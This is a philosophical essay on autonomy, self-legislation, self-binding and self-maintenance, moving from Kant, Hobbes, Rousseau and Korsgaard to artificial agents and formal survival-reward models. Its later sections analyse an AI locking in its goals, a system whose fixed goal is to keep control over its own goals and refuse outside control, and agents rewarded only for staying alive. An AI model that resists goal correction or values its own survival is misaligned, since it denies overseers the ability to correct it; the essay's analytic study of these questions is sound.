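Kosch measures independence by the plans it makes possible, so her standard might seem only to restate what people already want. The villagers want a barrier because they want orchards and potteries. If independence mattered only for this reason, it would be a means to those things, and calling it a final end would add nothing.

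Her standard depends less on present plans than that. The villagers can know that floods are likely to get in the way without knowing what their grandchildren will want. Leffler makes a related argument that agents whose desires may change have reason to learn about their surroundings, whatever they want now. But he bases this reason on desires they might come to have, and he allows that their present desires may limit which possibilities matter.

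The barrier increases people's independence, whatever their plans are, if it makes every possible plan at least as likely to succeed, makes some more likely, and uses no resources that people could have used elsewhere. Real choices are seldom like this. The barrier helps with orchards and the road helps with trade, so to compare them we have to decide which plans to count and how much each one matters. If we counted every conceivable plan, we would also count trivial gains, such as a new way to arrange pebbles on a windowsill.

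Kosch counts only *rational* plans, but this doesn't settle the matter. If a rational plan is one that increases independence, the definition is circular. If it is one the agent could endorse on reflection, we need to know what else she cares about. If its steps only have to fit together, the pebble example is still a problem.

Kosch's argument that every agent should seek material independence has a similar limit. She recommends a secure environment because people need one to set ends, which makes security a means to formal independence. Formal independence, as Leffler notes in explaining her view, is compatible with acting in almost any way. So the content Kosch supplies doesn't depend on any particular plan, but it does depend on agents having other ends or expecting to acquire them. An agent that had no other ends and expected none could still want the river under control for its own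 sake. But it could decide whether the barrier or the road made it more independent only by counting plans it had no interest in carrying out.

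## Sovereignty and the power to bind oneself

Kant described autonomy as the will giving itself a law, and Fichte later held that the standard for a will must come from within it. A sovereign agent answers to no higher authority, so it seems to have nowhere else to get a law. But it isn't obvious how an agent could choose such a law, or how the law could bind the agent afterwards.

### The paradox of self-legislation

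Suppose a woman who lives alone on an island makes it a rule to get up at five. If she chose five because getting up early is good for her health, she was already relying on a norm, that she should look after her health. If she relied on no norm at all, she could just as well have chosen noon, and it is hard to see why she should get up at five. She might say that she gave herself the norm about health too. But then we can ask what guided her in doing that, and she can't have been giving herself norms forever.

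Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019), in *Autonomy Without Paradox*, report that critics of Kant such as Terry Pinkard call this the "Kantian paradox". O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, describes it as a dilemma in which self-legislation is either redundant or arbitrary. He also points out that we can ask why the woman should make any laws, as well as which ones. If all her reasons come from laws she has made, she had no reason to make the first one.

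The dilemma is most serious for people who think that *every* norm is self-made. It is less serious for someone who has self-government as a final goal, since a final goal needs no further reason. If the woman wants above all to govern herself, this goal can guide her first laws. For example, it gives her a reason not to adopt a rule of obeying the next person who lands on the island. But it gives her no reason to get up at one hour rather than another. An agent that wanted only sovereignty would have to choose most of its laws arbitrarily.

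### Kantian replies

Kant can't accept arbitrary laws, because he thinks the moral law binds everyone unconditionally. Some interpreters therefore suggest that we may be responsible only for the obligation to obey the law, since Kant distinguished the author of that obligation from the author of the law's content. Similarly, a town council that adopts a national building code makes the code binding in the town but doesn't write it. Other interpreters add that the lawgiver is practical reason, which is the same in everyone, rather than an individual person.

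This removes the whim, but Kleingeld and Willaschek point out that it also makes the lawgiving harder to understand. A council makes a law by voting at a particular time, but it is unclear what timeless, impersonal reason does when it "gives" one. Wood therefore treats self-legislation as only a way of regarding the moral law.

Kleingeld and Willaschek go further and argue that Kant never clearly claimed that we legislate the moral law. On their reading, it is a basic principle of practical reason that nobody made, and we recognise its authority when we deliberate. Self-legislation concerns more specific laws, such as the law against lying. We find these by asking whether our own principles could serve as laws for everyone, and even then we only act *as if* we were legislating. The paradox disappears for them because nobody legislated the norm that guides the lawgiving. Scholars still disagree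 about Kant's considered view. Kleingeld has argued elsewhere that Kant abandoned his Principle of Autonomy, while Baiasu (2023), in *How Far Do We Self-legislate?*, replies that Kant would not have needed to.

Christine Korsgaard keeps the more ambitious claim that people create values by making laws for themselves. She argues that people can't avoid acting, and that they can act only on principles they have made their own. They get these principles from "practical identities", such as being someone's brother or a vegetarian. A person can give up some of these identities, but without any she would have no reason to do anything. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values herself under any such identity is committed to valuing her own rational agency.

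O'Shea objects that knowing we must have some identity doesn't tell us which one to have. A nurse who is thinking of becoming a farmer learns only that she must be something. Morality may forbid her to become an assassin, but it permits both nursing and farming. Korsgaard could answer that the nurse's own endorsement settles the matter. O'Shea thinks this leaves too much of the nurse's life to whatever she happens to care about, especially since Korsgaard criticises other philosophers for ending their justifications too early.

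Onora O'Neill instead makes reason the lawgiver. Its principles must be ones that others could follow, which rules out principles of injury and deception, for example. O'Shea replies that this requirement matters only to people who want to communicate and coordinate with others. Nearly everyone does, but O'Neill rejects rival theories for relying on assumptions that some people may not accept. She could argue that everyone has projects that sometimes require help, but O'Shea thinks O'Neill would then have to show that no rational being could adopt an entirely self-sufficient set of projects.

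Sharon Street accepts the arbitrariness and asks only that a person's values cohere. A factory owner, for instance, can't resolve both always to maximise profit and never to profit from unsafe working conditions, but otherwise her own judgments determine what reasons she has. O'Shea considers relativism about value a serious drawback of grounding norms in autonomy. That relativism would matter little to an agent that wanted only to be sovereign, since such an agent doesn't need anyone else to share its values.

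*Is the autonomy of the will a paradoxical idea?* (Bertea 2023) argues that the paradox affects only some conceptions of autonomy. Bertea thinks autonomy must belong to the agent's own will and must also involve something she can't dismiss whenever she likes. He finds both features in what he calls the constitutive will, the set of capacities anyone needs to act at all. These capacities are the agent's own, but she can't discard them and remain an agent. Bertea presents this as a conditional solution, because it depends on a controversial theory of agency that he doesn't try to defend.

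O'Shea's own solution comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff, who held that a reasonable man is a law unto himself because he understands what the law of nature requires. He adopts this law as his own, although he didn't make it. Similarly, a driver who slows down near a school because she sees the danger to the children is not just obeying the police.

Wolff's view and Kleingeld and Willaschek's reading of Kant escape the paradox by allowing a norm that the agent did not make. This seems compatible with autonomy, since an agent can follow such a norm by its own judgement. It may even be compatible with sovereignty, since a king's inability to make a contradiction true doesn't give him a rival ruler. However, an agent that insisted on being the source of every norm it followed would still face the dilemma.

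### Whether anyone can bind himself

Suppose the woman on the island has made a rule that she must get up at five. The next morning is cold, so she repeals the rule and goes back to sleep. It is hard to say that she has broken a law.

Thomas Hobbes argues in chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651) that nobody can be bound to himself alone, because "he that can bind can release". A sovereign, whether a king or an assembly, can repeal any law that troubles it, and Hobbes argues that anyone who can be free when he likes is free already.

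One might object that repeal can take time. Suppose a king decrees that no law may be repealed without a month's notice, and later bans hunting. It seems he can't hunt for at least a month. But Hobbes could reply that the notice decree delays the king only if he can't repeal it immediately, in which case he no longer has the power that Hobbes ascribes to a sovereign.

Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), accepts the principle that promises to oneself don't bind, but denies that it releases citizens from the agreement that creates a state. Each citizen has two roles, as a member of the sovereign people and as a subject. His obligation is to a whole that he is only part of, so he can't cancel it by himself. The people as a whole has only one role in relation to itself, and is therefore like an individual making a contract with himself. Rousseau concludes that no fundamental law can bind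 it, not even the social contract. He later adds that the sovereign can will what a certain man wills now, but can't commit itself to willing whatever he wills tomorrow.

A sovereign can still make plans. Hobbes thinks that an old law gets its authority from the present sovereign, whoever first made it, and that silence can be a sign of consent. If the woman gets up at five every day for a year, she may simply have seen no reason to change her plan, rather than be obeying her past self. A sovereign agent can therefore keep its past decisions, but if Hobbes is right, it can't be bound by a law it has decided to repeal.

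To get such a law, it needs someone else. In *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, Samuel (2023) distinguishes a duty that merely concerns another person from a duty owed to that person. If a man promises himself to smile at strangers and doesn't smile at one, he breaks his promise but doesn't wrong the stranger. But if he promises his daughter to be home by six, he owes it to her, and normally only she can release him. Samuel suspects that Korsgaard's theory can't explain this difference, because it derives our obligations to other people from our relation to ourselves. The difference also suggests that someone can bind himself, despite Hobbes's argument, by giving another person the power to release him.

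A person can also bind himself physically. A smoker who throws his last cigarettes off a ferry can't smoke until he reaches land. Hobbes's argument doesn't apply to him because he has made no law that he could repeal.

### Two kinds of unlimited power

Rousseau says that a sovereign people can make agreements with outsiders but can never give up part of itself or submit to another sovereign, because doing so would be "self-annihilation". But even if an act would destroy the sovereign, it doesn't follow that the sovereign can't perform it.

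In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two possible meanings of unlimited power. A parliament with *continuing* power always has unlimited power, so it can't restrict its own future power. A parliament with *self-embracing* power can permanently restrict itself, so its power may not stay unlimited. Suppose a parliament grants a colony independence by a law that forbids any future repeal. If its power is continuing, a later parliament can still repeal the law, even if the former colony doesn't accept the repeal, but if its power is self-embracing, the prohibition can hold.

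Hart compared these with two ways of imagining an omnipotent God, one who can never lose his power and one who can give it up. He thought both kinds of power were coherent. The rule that the legal system accepted determined which kind the British Parliament had, and in his view Parliament had continuing power.

John Stuart Mill considered a similar question about individuals in *On Liberty* (1859), asking whether the law should enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. Mill usually wanted to let people make decisions about their own lives. But a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be free not to be free. Rousseau also rejected agreements of slavery, but on the ground that an agreement wholly at one party's expense is absurd.

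In Hart's terms, Mill wanted people to have continuing power over their lives. He doesn't show that giving up one's freedom is incoherent, and a person may have a strong reason to do it. For example, a man might sell himself into slavery to pay for an operation that will save his daughter's life. Mill's argument is stronger against someone who values only freedom, because selling himself would destroy the only thing he wants.

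A simple example shows what an agent gives up by having each kind of power. Suppose an island's assembly decides every year whether the islanders will fish or farm. In the first year, an empire offers to take over the island permanently.

| The assembly's power | Choices in year 1 | Choices in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It can't give up its power | Fish or farm | Fish or farm |
| It can give up its power | Fish, farm or submit | Fish or farm if it hasn't submitted, none if it has |

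No constitution can both allow an assembly to give up its sovereignty and guarantee that the assembly will keep it. If the assembly can give up its sovereignty in the first year, it may not have it in the second, and a rule that prevents this takes away the assembly's power to submit. "As much sovereignty as possible" therefore doesn't pick out a single arrangement.

The goal of *remaining* sovereign does favour lacking the power to submit. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assembly will panic during a hard winter and submit if it can. If nothing else threatens the island, the assembly has a 95% chance of governing in the second year with the power to submit and a 100% chance without it.

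But the assembly may be unable to give itself this guarantee. Suppose it passes a law against submitting. If it can repeal the law, it will do so when it panics, and then submit. If it can't repeal the law, it has permanently limited its own power, which only an assembly with self-embracing power can do. So an assembly that can never give up its power must get the guarantee from something other than its own laws, such as a rule that its courts accept.

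The goal also depends on whether sovereignty has to be continuous. Suppose a man can expect to govern himself for three more years. An operation would give him twenty, but other people would make all his decisions for a month while he recovered. He should refuse if he wants to govern himself at every moment, and accept if he wants as much self-government as possible over his life. Both goals are well defined, though most people who value independence would probably accept the operation.

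### Locking in a final goal

An artificial agent might be able to rewrite its own goal, or to make rewriting it impossible. Engineers usually call an artificial agent autonomous if it can operate without human guidance. A self-driving car may be autonomous in this sense even though its passengers decide where it goes. In 2020 the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig contrasted this with "full autonomy", the capacity to choose one's own goal. He argued that an artificial agent with a general understanding of the world could have full autonomy.

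Totschnig opposes a view he attributes to Bostrom, Omohundro, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. He calls their reasoning the finality argument. The argument is that an agent judges each possible action by its current final goal. Changing this goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so a rational agent won't make the change. Bostrom's example is a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to make paper clips and which would eventually turn everything into them. Defenders of this view say that people change their deepest goals because evolution has given them a jumble of motives and no truly final goal.

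According to the finality argument, an agent that can rewrite its goal is like Hobbes's sovereign. Nothing stops it from repealing the goal, but it doesn't want to. An accident or an intruder might still change the goal, so the agent has a reason to lock it in, for example by storing it in memory that nobody can alter. Like the smoker on the ferry, it would then be unable to change the goal, whether or not any law forbade it.

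Whether an agent loses anything by binding itself irreversibly depends on what it wants. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. He is glad to stay, but he isn't free to leave. A machine that wants only paper clips would be in a similar position and need not mind. An agent that wants to be sovereign should mind, because from then on it would be bound by a past decision it could no longer reverse.

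Totschnig objects that the finality argument treats an agent's goal as separate from its beliefs. A goal's meaning depends on how the agent understands the world, and that understanding can change as the agent learns. He borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen about a machine whose goal is to make paper clips. Petersen asks whether something still counts as a paper clip once all the paper, and everyone who might clip it, has been turned into paper clips. If not, the machine has a reason to stop much earlier. A technical description of the object would help, but Totschnig thinks it could never remove the problem entirely, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may be wrong. For example, a doctor today who inherited the goal of protecting a patient's "vital force" would have to reinterpret it or give it up.

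Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence would understand that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and would therefore abandon a goal it found baseless. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an individual's will, but Totschnig thinks that on each theory we should expect the agent to change its original goal when it finds values in that source. He concludes that we need not fear the paper-clip machine, but also can't hope to control a human-level AI.

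The argument about meaning is a good reason to doubt that locking in the words of a goal would lock in an agent's behaviour, but it is less convincing as an argument for full autonomy. Defenders of the finality argument already accept that an agent given the goal of "serving humanity" would have to learn what this means, and they can say that its goal stays the same while its understanding improves. A doctor who stops bleeding her patients after learning that it harms them still wants to heal them. Totschnig answers that an AI might reinterpret its goal in such unexpected ways that we should, for practical purposes, treat it as choosing its own goal. That may be true for an engineer trying to predict the agent's behaviour, but an agent that interprets its goal unpredictably still hasn't decided to want something else.

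The argument about validity is the weaker of the two, though Totschnig considers it incontrovertible. If the machine wants paper clips only because they serve some value, that value is its final goal, and the finality argument applies to the value instead. If it wants them for their own sake, it might go on wanting them even after learning that nothing supports this goal. A mother doesn't usually stop loving her son when she learns how evolution explains her love. Totschnig would have to show that any agent able to understand the question of validity would also care about the answer, which a defender of the orthogonality thesis would deny.

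The finality argument doesn't rule out goal changes that the agent doesn't choose, and Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals at all. An agent might also have a final goal that calls for revision, such as doing whatever it would judge best after further thought. So an artificial agent might change its goals, but a better understanding of the world doesn't guarantee that it will.

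### Autonomy as the one fixed goal

An agent might try to combine the two possibilities by keeping all its goals open to revision except one, the goal of remaining autonomous. Suppose an AI system has the fixed goal of keeping its ability to revise its other goals. The definition of this goal isn't circular, because we can describe the ability without mentioning the goal of keeping it. But the ability must cover only the system's other goals, because if the system had to be able to revise all its goals, including this one, this goal could not be fixed.

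The fixed goal would sometimes guide the system's choices. If a company offered to double the system's speed in return for permanent control over its goals, the system would have to refuse. But the fixed goal wouldn't help it decide whether to take up chess or astronomy, unless one was more likely to make it lose control over its goals.

Totschnig would not call this system fully autonomous, because he denies full autonomy to any agent with a predetermined goal that it can't change. The constraint on the system resembles the one on a person in Mill's society, who can't sell himself into slavery, but it goes further. Mill's citizen may stop caring about freedom and spend his life doing whatever a guru tells him, as long as he can still leave, whereas the system can't stop wanting to be autonomous. A designer who cared about the system's autonomy might therefore do better to protect its *ability*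 to revise its goals and let it decide how much to value that ability.

If Totschnig is right about meaning, fixing the goal might not keep the system autonomous. The system might come to believe that autonomy consists in following reason, and that its makers reason better than it does. Or it might accept Rousseau's claim that a citizen whom the community compels to obey the general will is "forced to be free". In either case, it could submit to someone else while believing it was still pursuing its goal.

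An agent can want to remain sovereign, but it can't lock in that goal without giving up some of its sovereignty. A defender of the fixed goal might appeal to Bertea's idea that agents can't discard the capacities that make them agents, but this shows at most that an agent needs those capacities whenever it acts. A man who sells himself into slavery must be able to choose when he signs the contract, but signing it doesn't require him to be able to choose the next day. If an agent can't revise the goal of remaining autonomous, something other than the nature of action must have fixed that goal. The agent is then bound either by its makers' decision or by its own past decision, and in both cases it isn't sovereign in the strict sense.

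## Agents and organisms that make themselves

An agent that keeps making itself might seem bound by neither its makers nor its past decisions. Korsgaard thinks people are such agents. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that people make themselves into agents by acting, so in choosing what to do they also decide who to be. She compares this to the way living things continually rebuild themselves. If acting and living both consist in maintaining oneself, self-preservation might be part of being an agent, not just one goal an agent could have.

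### The paradox of self-constitution

In her second chapter, Korsgaard raises what she calls the paradox of self-constitution. Making oneself seems impossible, because a person can't do it unless she already exists, and if she already exists, she doesn't need to.

Korsgaard replies with the example of a giraffe, which eats leaves, turns them into giraffe tissue, and uses its body to reach more leaves. Being a giraffe consists in this kind of activity, so no finished giraffe exists before the activity begins. We therefore shouldn't picture an agent that makes itself as a craftsman who is somehow his own product. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, explains that Korsgaard means self-maintenance as much as self-creation, an "endless activity" that lasts as long as the person does.

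People also have to unify themselves in a way that giraffes don't. A giraffe that feels like running usually just runs, but a woman who notices the same impulse can ask whether she should. Korsgaard thinks this self-awareness divides the woman into the impulse and the part of her that decides, and that she reunites them by choosing on a principle. Korsgaard's example of someone who fails to unify himself is Jeremy, a student who keeps leaving things half done when something else catches his attention. As Katsafanas reconstructs the argument, a movement counts as an action only if it comes from the agent as a unified whole, and the only principle that fully unifies an agent is Kant's categorical imperative, the requirement to act on principles one could will as universal laws.

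On Korsgaard's view, something that entirely failed to act on principle would never have become an agent at all. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of the book, rejects the picture of an agent who first exists, then chooses irrationally and ceases to exist.

People can come to act on principles gradually, so no action has to create the person who performs it. Chappell compares this to learning to read. A boy may clearly be unable to read at the start of June and able to read by July, without becoming a reader on any particular day. In the same way, a girl's half-formed habits at seven can help her make a decision at eight, and that decision can strengthen the habits she has at nine.

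### Which self to make

This explains how a person could become an agent gradually, but not which principles she should adopt as she does. Seeman (2016), in *The “Paradox of Self‐Constitution” and Korsgaard's Two Conceptions of Maxims for Action*, finds two accounts of principles in Korsgaard's work. In one, an agent who is already well formed tests possible principles to see which should count as reasons or laws, while in the other, the form of the principle makes the agent well formed. Each account depends on the other, and Seeman argues that this creates an arbitrariness that undermines the formation of moral laws.

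Placing the steps in order over time only partly answers this. Suppose one sister grows up valuing loyalty and another grows up valuing ambition. Each tests new principles against the ones she already has, and each becomes more unified over time. Neither sister's development involves a constitutive circle, but the process would have worked equally well from either starting point. O'Shea's charge that self-made laws are arbitrary therefore also applies to selves made in this way.

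Korsgaard could answer that the categorical imperative rules out some starting points, but the sisters may both pass that test. A single person can also face two ways of unifying her life. In an example of Parfit's that Korsgaard discusses, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to become conservative with age. He signs a document giving away the land he will inherit, which only his wife can revoke, and tells her to regard him as dead if he loses his ideals. Korsgaard asks why he can't hold himself to the plan if his wife can. She thinks he has to decide now which values are justified. This is good advice, but the wish to be one person doesn't tell him what to decide, because he could unify his life either by staying a socialist or by becoming a conservative now. He also needs a view about who should own the land.

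The critical notice raises a related problem. Korsgaard says that a person who merely watches her desires compete is a spectator, so she has to identify with a principle for choosing between them. But she can also step back from the principle and ask whether it is just one more force at work in her. Korsgaard has replied elsewhere that this questioning stops at principles that are constitutive of action. According to the notice, Korsgaard can't assume that action has such principles in an argument meant to show that it does.

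People often stop reflecting before they reach any principle. The notice uses Frankfurt's example of a mother who decides she has good reason to give up her child for adoption, but can't bring herself to sign the papers. She acts on her wish to keep this child, and she need not think other mothers should do the same. It is hard to believe that she isn't really acting.

### How a cell rebuilds itself

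In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant calls a thing a *natural purpose* if it is, in a certain sense, both the cause and the effect of itself. A tree, for example, produces other trees of its species, and produces itself by turning what it absorbs into its own substance. Its parts also sustain one another, since the leaves grow from the tree and the tree dies if it repeatedly loses them. In a watch, by contrast, one wheel moves another but doesn't make or replace it. Kant thought we have to regard organisms this way to study them, but he didn't claim to know that nature has purposes.

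In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which keep the network going and form its boundary. In 1974 they and Ricardo Uribe published a computer simulation of a very simple case. A catalyst turns particles into links, which join in a chain around it. Links sometimes fall apart, but particles pass through the chain and the catalyst turns them into new links that can fill the gaps. The chain keeps the catalyst from drifting away.

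*Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015), by Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio, describes this mutual dependence more exactly. A *constraint* affects a process but stays the same while the process happens. For example, an enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged, although it will eventually wear out. One constraint depends on another if the second acts on a process that produces or maintains the first. A set of constraints has *closure* if each of them depends on at least one other in the set, and at least one other depends on it. The water cycle lacks closure because rain doesn't build the mountains that direct it back to the sea.

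A cell's membrane and enzymes are a simple example of closure. The membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work, and the enzymes help make the material that repairs the membrane. Suppose a complete membrane has 100 patches, and a tenth of its patches break down every hour. The enzymes make ten new patches an hour as long as the membrane has at least 60 patches, but below that the enzymes leak out and make none.

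| Condition of the cell | Patches at noon | Lost by one o'clock | Made by one o'clock | Patches at one o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Damaged | 80 | 8 | 10 | 82 |
| Badly damaged | 50 | 5 | 0 | 45 |

The healthy cell stays as it is, the damaged cell gradually recovers, and the badly damaged cell wastes away. The patches present at noon keep the enzymes in, and the enzymes make patches that will be there at one o'clock. No patch has to help make itself, so this is a causal loop and not a constitutive circle.

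The loop doesn't explain where the cell got its first 60 patches. Real cells inherit a working membrane from a parent cell, and the first cells presumably developed step by step from simpler chemistry. So a cell makes itself only in the sense that it rebuilds itself.

This supports Korsgaard's reply to the paradox, but it doesn't help her with Seeman's criticism. A giraffe inherits its form and can't choose to rebuild itself as a zebra, but a person who makes herself by choosing principles has more than one form available, and biology doesn't settle which one she should choose.

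The comparison also causes trouble for Korsgaard's account of bad actions. Her account faces Clark's objection to Velleman, that behaviour which misses the standard isn't action at all. She answers that a bad action constitutes its agent less well and is therefore less of an action. Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, objects that the standard then applies less to an action the worse the action is, so the criticism loses force when someone most deserves it. He also points out that Aristotle, whom Korsgaard follows, denied that one man can be more of a man than another. The damaged cell supports this point, since it works less well than the healthy one but is just as much a cell.

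Katsafanas suggests instead that *aiming* at unity makes something an action and *achieving* unity makes it a good one. This leaves room for bad actions, but it makes the biological comparison less useful, because we know that a cell maintains itself, but it is much less clear that it aims to.

### Whether self-maintenance is a cell's goal

The best reason for ascribing a goal to the cell is that the cell can succeed or fail regardless of what anyone else wants. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009), Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno argue that a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helps maintain the organism, which in turn maintains the heart. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't a function because it doesn't help maintain the organism. A heart that stops pumping has therefore failed by a standard that doesn't come from a designer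 or an observer.

Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production alone isn't enough, because a system can produce itself until it falls apart without responding to the danger. He added *adaptivity*, the ability to detect that conditions are getting worse and respond. A bacterium that swims towards sugar before it runs out of energy has this ability, and its behaviour looks much more like the pursuit of a goal.

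Maturana and Varela held that living systems have no purposes and that purpose is only part of an observer's description of them. Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant* (2002), he and Andreas Weber argued that organisms really are natural purposes, and that we can recognise this because we are living things ourselves.

One can accept that cells regulate themselves and still deny that they have goals. A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom when someone pushes it, and nobody thinks it is trying to. Defenders of cellular goals can reply that a cell must repair itself to keep existing, whereas the ball would still exist if it stayed near the rim. But a candle flame also depends on its own effects, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Mossio and his colleagues exclude the flame because it doesn't have several distinct constraints that maintain one another. That is a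 real difference, but it is hard to see why adding such constraints should turn an effect into a goal.

Some cells also destroy themselves. As a human hand forms in the womb, cells between the fingers break themselves down, which helps the fingers separate. If every cell's goal were its own survival, these cells would be working against that goal. Salmon that die after spawning raise the same difficulty for the view that the goal belongs to the whole organism.

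Closure is most useful for saying what survives. It lets us describe a cell as a set of parts that maintain one another, without mentioning a goal of survival. Spinoza's striving seemed to need this kind of independent description. Closure may also give us a standard for when a part is working properly. But a process can keep itself going without wanting anything, so closure doesn't show that survival is the cell's final goal.

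### Piper on a condition of every choice

Adrian Piper's *Pseudorationality* treats self-preservation as basic to human agents, but not as something they choose. Piper uses "literal self-preservation" to mean keeping the self rationally intelligible when facts threaten to upset it. Keeping one's body safe is necessary for this but isn't enough. For example, a man who thinks of himself as generous might find from his bank records that he has given nothing away for ten years. He is in no physical danger, but he has to make sense of himself. He might revise his opinion of himself or decide that the records must be incomplete. Piper thinks our need to stay intelligible makes us prone to this second kind of response, of which self-deception is one form.

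She calls literal self-preservation a highest-order disposition, one that constrains all of a person's other dispositions and motives. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* (2013), she diagrams an agent's choices and shows this disposition neither starting from a choice nor leading to one. The agent never chooses it, because every choice presupposes it. It limits which choices the agent can make but doesn't produce any particular choice. A person's preferences have to be consistent with the disposition, but not the other way around.

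If Piper is right, self-preservation in her sense is not a final goal. A final goal explains why someone chose one thing over another, whereas literal self-preservation is more like grammar, which limits what a speaker can say but doesn't determine what she talks about. Velleman similarly places the aim of autonomy below the level of an agent's ends.

But a person may still be able to choose to preserve her own intelligibility. A woman in the early stages of dementia may take a drug and keep a diary because she wants her life to make sense to her next year. Her decision presupposes that she is intelligible to herself now, but not that she will be next year. Piper could say that the woman is choosing the drug and the diary, and that the disposition itself is still only in the background. Even so, she chooses them because they may help to preserve what Piper calls the self. Her intelligibility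 to herself is therefore a condition of her choosing now, and keeping it can also be her goal, though nothing in Piper's argument shows that it has to be.

### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's theory is a form of *constitutivism*, the view that certain standards apply to agents simply because of what it is to be an agent. *Agency, shmagency* (Enoch, 2006) makes the best-known objection. Suppose we convince someone that she can't be an agent without aiming at self-constitution. She might reply that she doesn't mind what we call her, and that she is happy to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but doesn't have this aim.

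Katsafanas compares such a person to two people who move their rooks diagonally. If we tell them that this isn't chess, they can say they are playing "shmess", and the rules of chess then give them no reason to move their rooks differently. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, reports a similar complaint from the philosopher Paul Guyer, that telling someone what she must do to be an agent only raises the question of why she should care about being one. Guyer thinks Korsgaard will eventually have to say that agency, or something like it, is simply valuable.

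Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has the largest *jurisdiction*, because anyone who plays chess, joins a club or leaves one is also acting as an agent. It is also *closed*, meaning we can't step outside it to decide whether to take part. A chess player can stop playing and ask whether chess is worth playing, but someone who asks whether agency is worthwhile is still acting as an agent, because they are looking for reasons and weighing them.

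Enoch later answered that it doesn't matter whether the sceptic can state her position consistently. He imagined a philosopher who argues in a paper that writing papers corrupts philosophy. She may be inconsistent, but people who write papers still have to ask whether she is right. He also said that the fact that you inescapably do something is no better a reason to think you should do it than the fact that you actually do it. Katsafanas replies that constitutivists start from what people inescapably *aim* at, but this reply relies on his Success principle, which Singh's objection already put in doubt.

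Katsafanas concludes that the objection works against some theories but not others. If "action" means any intentional activity, nobody can intentionally do something else instead. But if it means activity governed by a universal principle, Jeremy the student seems not to act in this sense for much of the day. Constitutivists may be tempted to use the first meaning to argue that agency is inescapable and the second to derive standards from it. Leffler thinks newer versions of Enoch's objection are still a serious problem for constitutivism.

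Even if Ferrero's reply succeeds, it doesn't show that self-preservation is everyone's goal. He accepts that a person can deliberately stop being an agent, by taking her own life or, less drastically, by going to sleep. She has to remain an agent until she has carried out her decision, but this gives her a reason to remain one only for that long, and her aim is to end her agency. Ferrero also says that there may be no guarantee that agents would approve of agency on reflection. So our inability to question agency from outside it doesn't settle whether we have reason to remain agents.

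### Whether artificial agents need to maintain themselves

Some researchers argue that a machine can't be an agent in the full sense unless it maintains itself. In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke claim that giving a robot a body and sensors isn't enough. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but the temperature matters to the people in the room, not to the thermostat. Froese and Ziemke propose that an artificial agent should generate its own identity as a system and regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay within the limits it needs to continue existing. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) suggest building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that they can detect damage to themselves and regulate their own condition. They hope such robots would have something like feelings and therefore behave more intelligently.

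A second argument concerns robustness, the ability to cope with surprises and opponents. Thinking takes time and energy, and in an unpredictable environment an agent can't think about everything. Supporters hold that an agent needs a self whose time and energy are being used, so that it has a basis for deciding what is worth thinking about. They add that agents that use their resources badly won't last. On this view, an agent's self is the continuing process by which it keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, rather than a fixed thing inside it.

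The second argument shows that an agent needs a budget, but not that the budget has to concern its own survival. A chess program with ten minutes left on its clock has to decide which moves to examine, and it can do this very well even though losing does it no harm. People can also provide an agent's upkeep. Language models, for example, write working programs on machines that technicians power, cool and repair. Such systems may be fragile in ways that organisms aren't, but finding out would require testing them. Self-maintenance doesn't guarantee flexible planning either, since an oak can maintain itself for centuries without planning anything.

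A patient on life support is a harder case. Machines can take over the work of her lungs and kidneys while she dictates her will, so an agent can leave much of its maintenance to others. Defenders of the biological view can fairly reply that her remaining cells are still rebuilding themselves, as the cells of all known human agents do. But this doesn't show that agency requires such cells, just as the fact that all known human agents contain carbon doesn't alone show that agency requires carbon.

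The first argument is harder to test because it is partly about what the word "agent" means. If agency includes self-maintenance by definition, then a machine that forms plans, carries them out and corrects its mistakes without maintaining itself isn't an agent. It could still be what Enoch calls a shmagent, and anyone affected by its plans would have just as much reason to pay attention to them. The claim that nothing *matters* to such a machine is more substantial. It may be true, but a system that repairs itself automatically might not care about anything either.

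Even if robust agency required self-maintenance, survival need not be the agent's final goal. Like Omohundro's chess machine, a robot that delivers medicines could maintain itself only to keep doing its job. If its designers wanted it to value survival for its own sake, they would still have to give it that goal.

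## Formal models of agents that seek only survival or options

Engineers who want an artificial agent to value survival for its own sake have to express that goal as a quantity the agent can maximise. The simplest way is to give the agent a signal worth 1 at every time step while it is alive and 0 once it is dead, and to have it maximise the total it can expect. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, writes this quantity as

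E[ Σ γ<sup>*t*</sup> × alive<sub>*t*</sub> ], summed over *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Here alive<sub>*t*</sub> is the signal at step *t*, and E is the expected value. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. With a discount of 0.9, the next step counts 0.9 times as much as the present one, and the tenth step from now counts about 0.35 times as much. Only being alive adds to the sum, so survival is this agent's only final goal.

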